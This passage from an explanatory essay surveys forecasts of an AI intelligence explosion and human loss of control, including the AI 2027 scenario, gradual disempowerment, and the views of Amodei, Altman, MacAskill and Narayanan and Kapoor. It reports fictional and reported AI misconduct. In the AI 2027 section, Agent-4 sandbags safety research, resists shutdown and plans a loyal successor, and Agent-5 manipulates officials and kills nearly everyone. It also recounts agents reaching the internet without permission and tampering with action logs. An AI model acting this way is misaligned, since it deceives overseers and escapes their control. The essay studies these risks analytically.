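There is strong evidence that ideas get harder to find, but it does not support Thorstad's conclusion. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, or just over four doublings of research effort. In the same period the number of components on a chip doubled about twenty times. By Chan's measure, r for chips was therefore close to 5, so returns were still far above 1 even though ideas had become much harder to find. This figure slightly overstates the case for an explosion, because Bloom's team measured effort by spending, which includes equipment, and a software loop would have to manage with the equipment it started with.

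Whether chess programs have improved steadily or exponentially depends on the scale. Their gains form a roughly straight line on the Elo scale, the usual rating of players' strength. But Ord points out that Elo is logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by those odds. Neither scale is the true measure of intelligence, which weakens both Thorstad's use of chess and any confident claim that intelligence itself will explode.

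Thorstad's remaining objections are stronger. A bottleneck in experiments or training time could stop the software loop, and nobody has shown that it would not. Building machines many times more intelligent than people might require high returns over a very long series of improvements. Chan's tenfold acceleration requires high returns only until software is about 370 times as efficient as at the start, and the price of a given level of AI performance has recently been falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, partly because of better chips. Thorstad's case against the prospect of machines many times more intelligent than people is therefore stronger than any case he has against a burst of fast progress that ends in a plateau.

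### What happens to people

Chan's equation assumes that AI does all the research, so it can't show whether companies would hand over the final decisions or what they would do if they disliked the results.

Ord describes this kind of model, which measures efficiency, as an explosion of labour because it multiplies workers without making any of them cleverer. He regards it as something like a lower bound, since the automated researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent. However, even unlimited computing and millions of automated programmers might not help with problems for which nobody can write a clear scoring rule, such as deciding what a society should want.

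People could also slow the growth on purpose. Li and colleagues calculate that assigning a fixed share of the automated workforce to safety research or other work, instead of improving AI, would only postpone the blow-up. Diverting half the workforce would move it from 19 months away to a little over four years away. A share that rises as AI improves could prevent it. On Chan's numbers, diverting 47 per cent of the workforce when AI is ten times as capable as today, and 85 per cent when it is a thousand times as capable, would turn the blow-up into ordinary exponential growth. Competing companies would find that hard to accept, since each would be giving up most of its research power.

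Outside the laboratory, Anthropic expects most people to experience change at the pace of whatever remains slow. More intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use, bring an election forward, or turn a stranger into an old friend in a weekend. In daily life, an explosion in software might therefore look like uneven acceleration. Chan and colleagues also worry about this slowness, but because laws and safeguards take years too. At their tenfold pace, a parliament elected for five years would see fifty years of AI progress at today's speed. Whether it could still steer the outcome would depend on who was able to stop the machines, not on the value of r.

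## Two scenarios in which people lose control

An intelligence explosion would fill data centres with capable machines, but Chan's equation does not cover who would control them. Two scenarios from early 2025 describe how people might lose control. In the abrupt one, machines with aims of their own outwit the company that built them. In the slow one, people lose their influence without any takeover, because the economy and the state stop needing them.

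### From coding assistants to Agent-4

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes the abrupt version month by month, following an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher whose rougher 2021 scenario foresaw American limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Eli Lifland is a leading competitive forecaster. They and three co-authors drew on about 25 exercises in which people acted out possible events, and on comments from more than 100 readers.

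OpenBrain focuses on models that are good at AI research, so that each can help build the next. The table compares the speed of its progress in algorithms with the speed its staff would reach without AI.

| Date in the story | Model | Speed of progress in algorithms | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times | Solves well-defined coding problems |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times | Nearly matches the best research engineers |
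| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times | Writes code better and faster than anyone |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 times | Does most of the research |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 times | Surpasses every human AI researcher |

These speeds already allow for bottlenecks. In March 2027 the copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times. Research still goes only four times as fast, because experiments need computing power and somebody has to choose good ones. Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress, and the other half comes from more computing, which keeps growing at its usual rate. The tenfold speed-up in June therefore makes AI as a whole improve about five times as fast.

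In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2, and both governments come to see the work as an arms race. In March OpenBrain lets its models reason in long strings of numbers instead of English. This is more efficient, but researchers can no longer read the reasoning.

OpenBrain trains its models to follow written rules, including honesty. But the training can reward only what the graders can check, and outside narrow technical subjects a claim that merely looks honest scores as well as an honest one. By September, Agent-4's aims differ from the rules. They are, roughly, to keep doing research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down, and it has almost no concern for people. It plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

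Researchers find signs of this but no proof. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better at some safety research, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to do the work badly. Tools that search a model's internal activity for signs of deception also flag Agent-4, but they have raised false alarms before. In October someone leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. The White House sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with DeepCent two months behind.

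### One decision, two endings

The story splits into two endings at this decision. In the ending that Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote first, the committee lets OpenBrain continue at almost full speed. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which wins people's trust by being extremely useful and hardly ever breaking a rule. December 2027 is a time of great optimism, but according to *AI 2027* it is probably also the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future.

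In one scenario, officials in 2028 almost always accept the advice of an AI called Agent-5. It persuades American generals that China is building terrible new weapons, while DeepCent's AI persuades Beijing that America is doing the same. By the end of the year, factories under AI direction make a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries sign a peace treaty, which is really a bargain between the two AIs, and replace both with a joint successor that is supposed to want both nations to flourish. Most people live on a luxurious basic income, and leaders only appear to be in charge. In mid-2030 the successor decides that people are in the way of its factories, kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

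In the other ending, the committee votes six to four to slow down, moved by public anger and its own fears. OpenBrain cuts the link through which copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts, so they have to write to one another in English. Researchers question isolated copies separately, catch them in contradictory lies and shut Agent-4 down. They replace it with models that reason in English. The first of these makes research only 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, but people can see what it is plotting and work out how to train a trustworthy successor.

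Superintelligence still arrives, in April 2028. People survive, disease and poverty decline, and most people no longer have to work. But a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the superintelligence, and it is unclear from the story whether they ever give that power back. Most of humanity has therefore lost control in this ending too, at least for a while, and whether it regains control depends on the committee members' goodwill and rivalries.

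The two endings also show that loss of control and extinction need separate arguments. In the first, people lose control two and a half years before they die. The AI gains rather little by killing them, since it goes on to spread through the solar system. According to a note in the text, it could mine Mercury and the asteroids and spare the Earth if the Earth mattered to it. Extinction therefore depends on the AI caring almost exactly nothing about people, and even then it is not certain. In the second ending, China's AI is just as indifferent to people, but it leaves the Earth alone as part of a deal with a stronger AI that does care about them.

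A comment in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* calls the first ending the only realistic one and says the second contains "wildly optimistic miracles". Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the second ending to show the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point, but they admit that its technical assumptions are optimistic.

### What rests on models and what on judgement

For 2025 and 2026, the scenario mostly extends trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. For each step from superhuman coding to superintelligence, the authors estimated how long people would need to make the software improvements without AI, then shortened the time to allow for its help. In the story, the steps take nine months, from March to December 2027. But the authors thought progress might be up to five times faster or slower, and at the slowest pace the steps would take almost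 four years.

*AI 2027* did not derive Agent-4's aims from a model, and it labels them best-guess speculation. It also says that if AI systems still reason in readable English when they automate research, bad aims will be much easier to notice, and the story should be more hopeful. For events from October 2027 onwards, the authors were guessing the strategy of minds better than their own, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

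A break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 gives some evidence for the coordination and concealment in the middle of the story, but not for the step in which Agent-4 acquires its aims. As Chan and colleagues describe it, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation coordinated over a makeshift message board, got on to the internet without permission and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks this followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover. According to Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over.

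Any story this detailed is unlikely to come true as written. If eight steps each had an 80 per cent chance, all eight would happen only about 17 per cent of the time. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepts this but says that working through specific events is useful even when a particular one is improbable. The ending can be more likely than the story, because other events may also lead to it.

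### The argument over the dates

The date for superhuman coding relied on measurements by METR, which records how long software tasks take skilled people and then finds the longest ones that AI completes reliably. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought the doubling time would keep shrinking, and their early date depends heavily on this. In early 2025 the best models could handle tasks that take people about 15 minutes with 80 per cent reliability. Reaching tasks that take two working years would require 14 more doublings.

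- If each doubling takes four months, the 14 doublings last until late 2029.
- If each takes 5 per cent less time than the one before, they last until the summer of 2028.
- If each takes 10 per cent less time, as one version of the forecast assumed, they last until the autumn of 2027.

The last two curves also have a finite-time singularity. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, so the tasks become infinitely long in the summer of 2028, however short they were at the start. A physicist who blogs as titotal raised this objection in June 2025. The infinity may be harmless. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubt that any finite length of task would mark the point at which AI can replace all of a company's programmers, and a good enough programmer can work on a project of any length.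 As with Ord's machine that stops making mistakes, the ability goes beyond what the scale can measure. But this gives no reason to prefer a reduction of 10 per cent to one of 5 per cent or none, and the date depends on that choice.

The forecasters have partly conceded the point. In July 2025 they revised the model, which moved its median date back by a year and a half. In August 2026 they wrote that relying on task length had "huge weaknesses" and added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

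In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario against events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the forecast pace, a figure they later raised to about 75. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the score came mostly from test results and data-centre construction, while the speed-up AI gave to research was only 17 per cent of the forecast. One of the forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue shows that customers find the models useful, but the scenario depends on the speed-up in research, so the objection was serious in early 2026.

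By November, METR had studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts actual progress five months ahead of the story. In August, even the most bullish model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a pace by November at less than 4 per cent.

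All six forecasters who signed the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows the work. Their separate methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task by the end of 2027. Lifland's median estimate for automated research had been about 2030.

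Such a large change after one report suggests that the dates are still unstable. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's date for fully automated coding in the same direction, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below half, and warns that a small change in how fast progress accelerates can move the date by a lot. He also notes, in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore cannot check the part of the report most relevant to whether the acceleration will last.

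In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI's real work there lags far behind the forecasts. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* had projected. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has not published such detailed figures. METR's estimate covers only Anthropic, so both findings could be correct if the companies are progressing at different speeds.

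### Forecasts of different events

Dates in forecasts about AI can refer to different events. Mowshowitz distinguishes, among others, the time until AI has some particular ability, until people can no longer change the outcome, until AI is visibly in charge, and until everyone is dead.

Lifland and his colleagues use 2027 as the date when AI could do one job, AI research. A company could have such AI for some time before people lost control, and people might keep control throughout. Lifland also worries that humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months, which is a much stronger claim. Mowshowitz expects automated researchers to build far better AI quickly, but he thinks it is unlikely, though a realistic possibility, that people will lose control of the future during 2027.

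Estimates of danger also cover different events. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano, speaking over three evenings in Toronto in November 2026, said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a material risk even within six to 18 months. His estimate of about 10%, reported by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, is for 2027 alone. If people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at roughly 50%.

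Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and running things as people do now. Anyone who tried to stop them, even the American president, would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) quotes this definition and Christiano's view that many people would quite likely die during the takeover or soon after it. Christiano's 10 per cent is therefore a risk of losing control, and some people survive in some of those futures.

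Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Christiano's similar figure covers only one year but includes outcomes other than extinction. Both figures are personal judgements.

The phrase "loss of control" causes confusion. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who complained that some people use it as a euphemism for human extinction, while others use it to mean something as mild as gradual disempowerment.

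### A state that no longer needs its workers

The second scenario, which sounds milder, comes from *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people both because people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because none of them can run without people's work, taxes, obedience and attention. AI can remove that dependence while leaving every law and election in place.

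Suppose a country taxes wages at 40 per cent and profits at 20 per cent. Machines then take over most of the work and quadruple output, while total wages stay the same.

| Billions a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 500 | 2,000 |
| Wages | 300 | 300 |
| Profits | 200 | 1,700 |
| Tax on wages | 120 | 120 |
| Tax on profits | 40 | 340 |
| Share of tax revenue from wages | 75% | 26% |

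No worker is poorer. But before the change, a general strike would have cost the government nearly all its revenue, because firms could not have made profits without their staff. After the change, if the machines can run without workers, the government would still collect 340 billion during a strike, more than twice its old total. It also has less financial reason to keep people healthy and educated.

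Governments also need people to carry out orders. In October 1989 some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, the East German security forces held back, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened. A government with automated police would not depend on officers' willingness to obey. Chan and colleagues argue more generally that automating key state functions reduces the human support anyone needs to seize or hold power.

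Each system can then weaken the others. Firms that pay most of the tax can expect favorable laws, which speed up automation. A government that tried to slow automation would fall behind its rivals. Meanwhile AI systems produce more of the news, entertainment and companionship that shape what voters want, so voters may see less reason to object. Normally voters can restrain firms, and customers and workers can embarrass governments. In this scenario these checks weaken together, although each decision to use AI may be sensible.

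### Would institutions hold?

Oil is the closest real example, because oil money also frees a government from taxing its people. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that oil-rich states tend to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed individual countries over many decades and found little sign that growing oil income made them less democratic. Norway was a settled democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it remains one. The evidence suggests that institutions formed before the money arrives can survive it, although Norway's government still needs Norwegians to work, fight and run the oilfields.

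Pensioners are another encouraging example. They do little paid work, and many receive more from the state than they pay in, yet politicians court them because they vote. But they are a minority, and the workers around them expect to become pensioners themselves. Nobody has seen whether voting would give people as much influence if almost everyone were in the pensioners' position.

Owners would keep their influence longer than workers, since somebody owns the machines and shareholders can dismiss managers. But a firm whose owners insisted on checking every decision would lose business to one that let its AI decide. And because most people own little, only some of humanity would be protected even if owners kept full control.

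AI systems that reliably do as they are told would help more, for instance by warning citizens that their influence was shrinking and helping them to organise. But a system that obeys a ministry or a company may not serve the public. In the second ending of *AI 2027*, a committee has more power than any government in history even though the machines are obedient. Obedient machines would prevent the first ending, but not a slow loss of control.

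### Resistance, and fear of the threshold

Jedlička objects that nobody in such scenarios organises in opposition. He points out that English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, that farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and that American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. He adds that the people now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were, and that Europe, China and the United States will not all adopt AI in the same way. He therefore thinks the smooth worldwide slide that Kulveit and colleagues describe is unlikely, and expects the path to branch or even reverse.

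He is right that people would resist. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state with AI-enhanced security forces could keep a revolution in check. This is only a partial answer, and he finds it inadequate, but his own examples support their case more than he allows. He concedes that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. The screenwriters had bargaining power because the studios still needed writers. Resistance works best while people can withhold something others need, so in the slow scenario it would have to come early, before most people had noticed any harm.

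Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" to mean a break in society caused by the expectation of a technological singularity, whether or not the machines ever arrive. He compares it to a bank run, in which customers who believe that a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. If enough people believe that a threshold is near, their protests, laws or conflicts may become strong enough to redirect the technology, which might prevent the predicted singularity. But he also allows that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power for decades, or that people might ignore the warnings.

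*AI 2027* already includes something like this. Public anger after the leaked memo helps produce the vote to slow down, so collective resistance helps decide which ending people get. The team behind the scenario is also trying to keep its forecast from coming true. In July 2026 it proposed an international deal to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade, with a slowdown that the United States and China could verify (Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026)). But a vivid story of a race could help bring the forecast about if governments conclude from it that they must win.

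Jedlička says nobody can predict when a social singularity would come or what form it would take, which makes the idea hard to test. But his definition requires the reaction to be strong enough to change how AI develops. The resignations and public warnings of autumn 2026 had not yet reached that level, since the companies were still building more powerful models.

### How the two scenarios compare

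In *AI 2027*, people lose control within a few months, and in the first ending human life ends less than three years later. Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing influence over years or decades, and give no date. People may stay alive and comfortable throughout, though extinction could follow if no part of the economy still served their needs. The slow scenario also brings the fourth kind of end closer, because officials and managers gradually lose the ability to follow the decisions made in their name.

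The abrupt scenario requires superhuman machines that hide aims their makers never intended. It could not happen if AI progress levelled off at human ability, or if developers learned to detect such aims. The slow scenario could happen even if machines were not superhuman and never disobeyed, as long as they were cheaper than people and good enough at most jobs. But AI would also have to spread through most of the economy, which many economists expect to take a long time, and people would have to put up with the results.

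The two scenarios also call for different defences. A few dozen people could stop Agent-4 if they acted within a few weeks and had convincing evidence. Gradual disempowerment has no single culprit or decisive moment, so a committee could not vote to stop it. To prevent it, people would have to secure their share of income and power in law while governments still depended on them.

The two scenarios can also happen together. In the first ending of *AI 2027*, people in 2029 live comfortably on a basic income while their leaders do jobs that no longer matter, much as they might after decades of gradual disempowerment. At that point, nobody can tell whether the machines are loyal, indifferent or waiting to turn against people, and nobody can do anything about it.

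## Two forecasts in which people stay in charge

Many forecasters expect AI to become extremely capable without taking control away from people, but they disagree about how fast it will change the world. Some expect about a century of progress in a decade, and think people can steer the result if they prepare. Others expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did, and think people will keep control partly because the change is slow.

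### The compressed 21st century

Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave the best-known fast forecast in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He assumes "powerful AI", a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He sums it up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought such a system might exist as early as 2026, and his forecast covers the five to ten years after it does.

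Amodei rejects the idea that such a system would transform the world within days, which is what he takes "the Singularity" to mean. He lists five things that would limit even very intelligent machines:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals take a certain time to react, whoever designs the experiment.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
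- Some systems are chaotic, so a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- People set limits through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments.
- Physical laws cap some things absolutely, such as the speed of light.

He expects machines to find ways around many of these limits over time, for instance by inventing cell tests to replace animal tests.

He thinks more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a tool such as gene editing or a new kind of microscope. He argues that more talent could make these discoveries at least ten times as frequent, because the same few people tend to make them and they often come later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, from the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. So he expects 50 to 100 years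 of biological progress in five to ten years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

Amodei is very sceptical that a century of progress could happen in one year, because some steps have to follow one another. Suppose a treatment needs four rounds of testing, and each takes a year because patients take that long to respond. Millions of virtual biologists could run thousands of such projects at once, but none would finish in under four years. Amodei assumes that each drug takes roughly a year and allows for a few attempts, which fits within the period he forecasts. He points out that regulators approved COVID vaccines within nine months, and argues that most trials are slow because most drugs barely work.

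The evidence that talent is the main shortage is thinner. Amodei's examples are discoveries that someone eventually made, and missed connections look obvious in hindsight. Scientists may also succeed repeatedly because their first success brings them money and staff. Nicholas Bloom's team, which measured the growing research effort needed for progress in chips, also found falling returns in research on cancer and heart disease. Amodei could answer that a million brilliant researchers are different from a million average ones, but nobody has been able to test that.

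He expects cures or prevention for nearly all infections, most cancers and Alzheimer's, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. Life expectancy also nearly doubled in the twentieth century, but mostly because fewer children died, and slowing ageing is a different problem. He does not expect minds to be copied into computers in the period he covers, so the people in his future, unlike those in Kurzweil's, remain biological. Their lives would change enormously, but in ways that medicine was already working towards.

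### Altman's smooth curve

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman wrote that the take-off had begun and was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He said people are amazed when a model writes a beautiful paragraph, and soon ask when it will write a novel. He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear and people to find new ones. He also expected that in the 2030s people would still love their families and swim in lakes.

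Altman also wrote that progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, though it is one smooth curve. That is true of an exponential curve, and Moravec made much the same point to Vinge in 1982. But Altman also describes feedback loops, in which robots build robots and AI speeds up AI research, and he says that progress would then be "quite different". If such loops develop, the curve may not stay smooth enough for people to adapt.

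He expected systems that could find new insights to arrive in 2026, which has happened at least in mathematics, and robots that could do real-world tasks to follow in 2027. His claim that people can adapt to almost anything is much harder to check than these forecasts. He bases it partly on how quickly people got used to chatbots, but people can get used to a machine without being able to control it.

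Altman does not assume that people will stay in control. He wants developers first to solve the alignment problem, which means making sure that AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He gives no argument in the essay that developers will succeed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanks him for publishing it but objects that the default is "for everything to be not fine".

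Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that a gradual singularity is also hard to recognise, because each new ability could count as another sign of it. He quotes Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, whose stricter test requires machines to escape control, set their own goals and be able to sustain themselves. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models escaped, but they were pursuing a task people had set, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson's test would detect a takeover, but not the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

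### The 31-hour missile crisis

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill, the philosopher who bet on explosive growth, and Fin Moorhouse, his colleague at the research organisation Forethought, forecast similar speeds but worry more about the people making decisions. They ask readers to imagine all the events of 1925 to 2025 taking place by 1935.

In this version, astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum, and the naval officer Vasily Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who helped negotiate, later wrote that a decision forced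 within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

If every process sped up tenfold, including thought, history would take the same course in a tenth of the time. The danger comes from uneven acceleration, because people still think, talk and learn at the old speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal length in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

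Institutions also have fixed timetables. In 2020 the American drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If progress were ten times as fast, five months of progress at the ordinary pace would happen during those 15 days. The regulator could have changed that rule, but nobody can make a person understand a new weapon ten times as fast.

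The argument for this pace is that AI research effort could grow much faster than human research effort, which grows by less than 5 per cent a year. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year and the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold, so an AI research workforce could grow 25-fold a year. If that continued after AI matched the work of all human researchers, total research effort after one year would be about 26 times what humans alone contributed at the start, and after two years about 626 times. Even if it took a hundredfold rise in effort to make progress ten times as fast, that would happen within a year and a half.

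The calculation covers only thinking, and it depends on growth continuing past that point. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect growth to slow as training runs reach limits on power and chips within about ten years. They also expect larger gains in mathematics and computer science than in fields where experiments are slow or expensive. One of their examples of a slow field is drug development, which is close to Amodei's most prominent example. They disagree with him mainly about how much testing a very good drug would need.

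MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a small group controlling superintelligence might seize power, that new weapons will appear, and that governments will have to decide quickly who owns resources in space and what rights digital minds have. They do not predict that people will stay in charge, but they think people cannot leave all these problems to well-behaved machines, since some will arrive before such machines do. Agreements to share power would also have to come early, because rivals are more likely to accept them while none knows who will win. Their proposals include spreading data centres across democratic countries and building AI tools that help people decide.

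### Amodei's second essay

Axios reported Amodei's much darker sequel on 26 January 2026. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, imagines 50 million geniuses appearing somewhere in the world around 2027 and asks what a national security adviser should fear. He lists five dangers:

- The geniuses might have hostile aims of their own.
- Terrorists might use them to cause destruction.
- A dictator or a company might use them to take power.
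- They might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth, even if they are peaceful.
- The speed of change might itself destabilise the world.

He does not think training inevitably makes AI seek power, and calls that argument too theoretical. Models pick up many human-like motives from the text they learn from, and few pursue a single goal relentlessly. But some of their strange behaviour could be persistent and destructive, so he thinks the risk is real. He also thought AI might be only one or two years from building its successor without help.

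Amodei also weakened his earlier assurance about ordinary people's place in the economy. Like Kulveit and colleagues a year earlier, he worries that democracy may fail once the economy no longer needs the population. The argument matters more coming from him, because it means the good outcome in his first essay, with obedient machines and cured diseases, could still end in people losing control.

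### From the laboratory to the factory floor

The main slow forecast is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published through the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that people can and should remain in control of AI as a tool, and that its largest effects will take decades. The word doesn't mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

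*AI as Normal Technology* separates four stages that forecasts often merge. Invention produces a new method, innovation turns it into products, adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and institutions adjust. The first three AI examples in the table come from Narayanan's slides of the same title.

| Stage | Example from AI | Example from electricity | What limits the speed |
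|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | The dynamo and the motor | Computing power, and too few unfashionable ideas |
| Innovation | A code editor with AI built in | Motors that a factory can buy | Making products reliable in real use |
| Adoption | Someone makes a simple app with AI | An owner replaces a steam engine with a motor | Habits, skills and doubt about the returns |
| Diffusion | Firms reorganise their work around AI | Factories follow the order of production | Changes to buildings, jobs, training and law |

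Electrification shows why the last stage can be the longest. Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David found that electricity hardly showed in productivity figures for nearly 40 years. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Machines that needed the most power had to stand close to the engine, and the shafts kept turning even when only one machine was in use.

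At first, many owners connected a large motor to the old shafts, which saved them little. The big gains came after engineers gave each machine its own motor, because owners could then place machines in the order of the work. That required new buildings, differently trained workers and new ways of managing them. By David's figures, electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and their share took about two more decades to reach half.

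If the four stages of some technology take 5, 5, 10 and 20 years, and AI makes the first two ten times as fast, the total falls only from 40 years to 31. Mainly for this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor treat rapid progress in AI laboratories as less worrying than *AI 2027* does.

They argue that each earlier stage also has its own limit on speed. At the invention stage, they cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations and found that new ideas are least likely to catch on in the fields that publish most. At the innovation stage, products have to work reliably where mistakes can cause serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but driverless cars needed more than two decades, because engineers cannot let a car learn from millions of crashes. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well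 in its maker's tests and then missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help to a doctor who has not yet noticed the illness.

People can have access to AI and still make little use of it. A survey from August 2024 found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this came to between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. In the OECD's *The goals and practices of institutions supporting the diffusion of artificial intelligence*, agencies that help companies adopt AI say adoption is delayed because managers can't tell what return they will get and underestimate how much of the firm will have to change.

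### Keeping machines capable but not powerful

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely, but they think people can prevent this capability from turning into power, the ability to change the world. Researchers who expect superintelligence usually doubt this and try instead to give powerful machines the right aims.

Their first reason is that tools have already made people "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors, and AI is another tool. A person with AI should therefore be about as capable as AI alone, except at tasks such as chess, where speed of calculation decides the result and the person adds almost nothing. As a test, they predicted that AI would not clearly beat trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

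The prediction about persuasion already looks doubtful. In 2025 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had an AI model and paid human persuaders try to sway people taking a quiz that rewarded correct answers. The AI was more persuasive, even when it steered people towards wrong answers that cost them money. Because those people were deceived about which answer was right, the experiment does not show that AI can talk someone into knowingly harming themselves, but fraud rarely requires that. On forecasting, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in late 2025 that the best human forecasters were still ahead of the best models, and projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026. The 2026 essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* challenges both predictions.

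Narayanan and Kapoor's second reason is that people can control machines in many ways without approving every action. Auditors can test a system before its release. Engineers can give it access only to what a task requires, make its actions reversible, or build in a limit that stops it automatically. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying tasks for AI and supervising it, much as factory workers monitor machines. They reject requiring approval for every action as a general method, because people would either approve without looking or lose business to a rival that didn't require approval.

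Narayanan and Kapoor's third reason is that badly controlled AI is bad business. Among driverless car companies, the cautious Waymo leads, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. This is fair evidence about products whose failures kill people on public roads, where regulators and customers can see who is to blame. It is weaker evidence about a gradual loss of influence that harms no particular customer. Their case for human control also has a large gap because it leaves out military AI, where one side can exploit a rival's caution.

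#### The revisions of 2026

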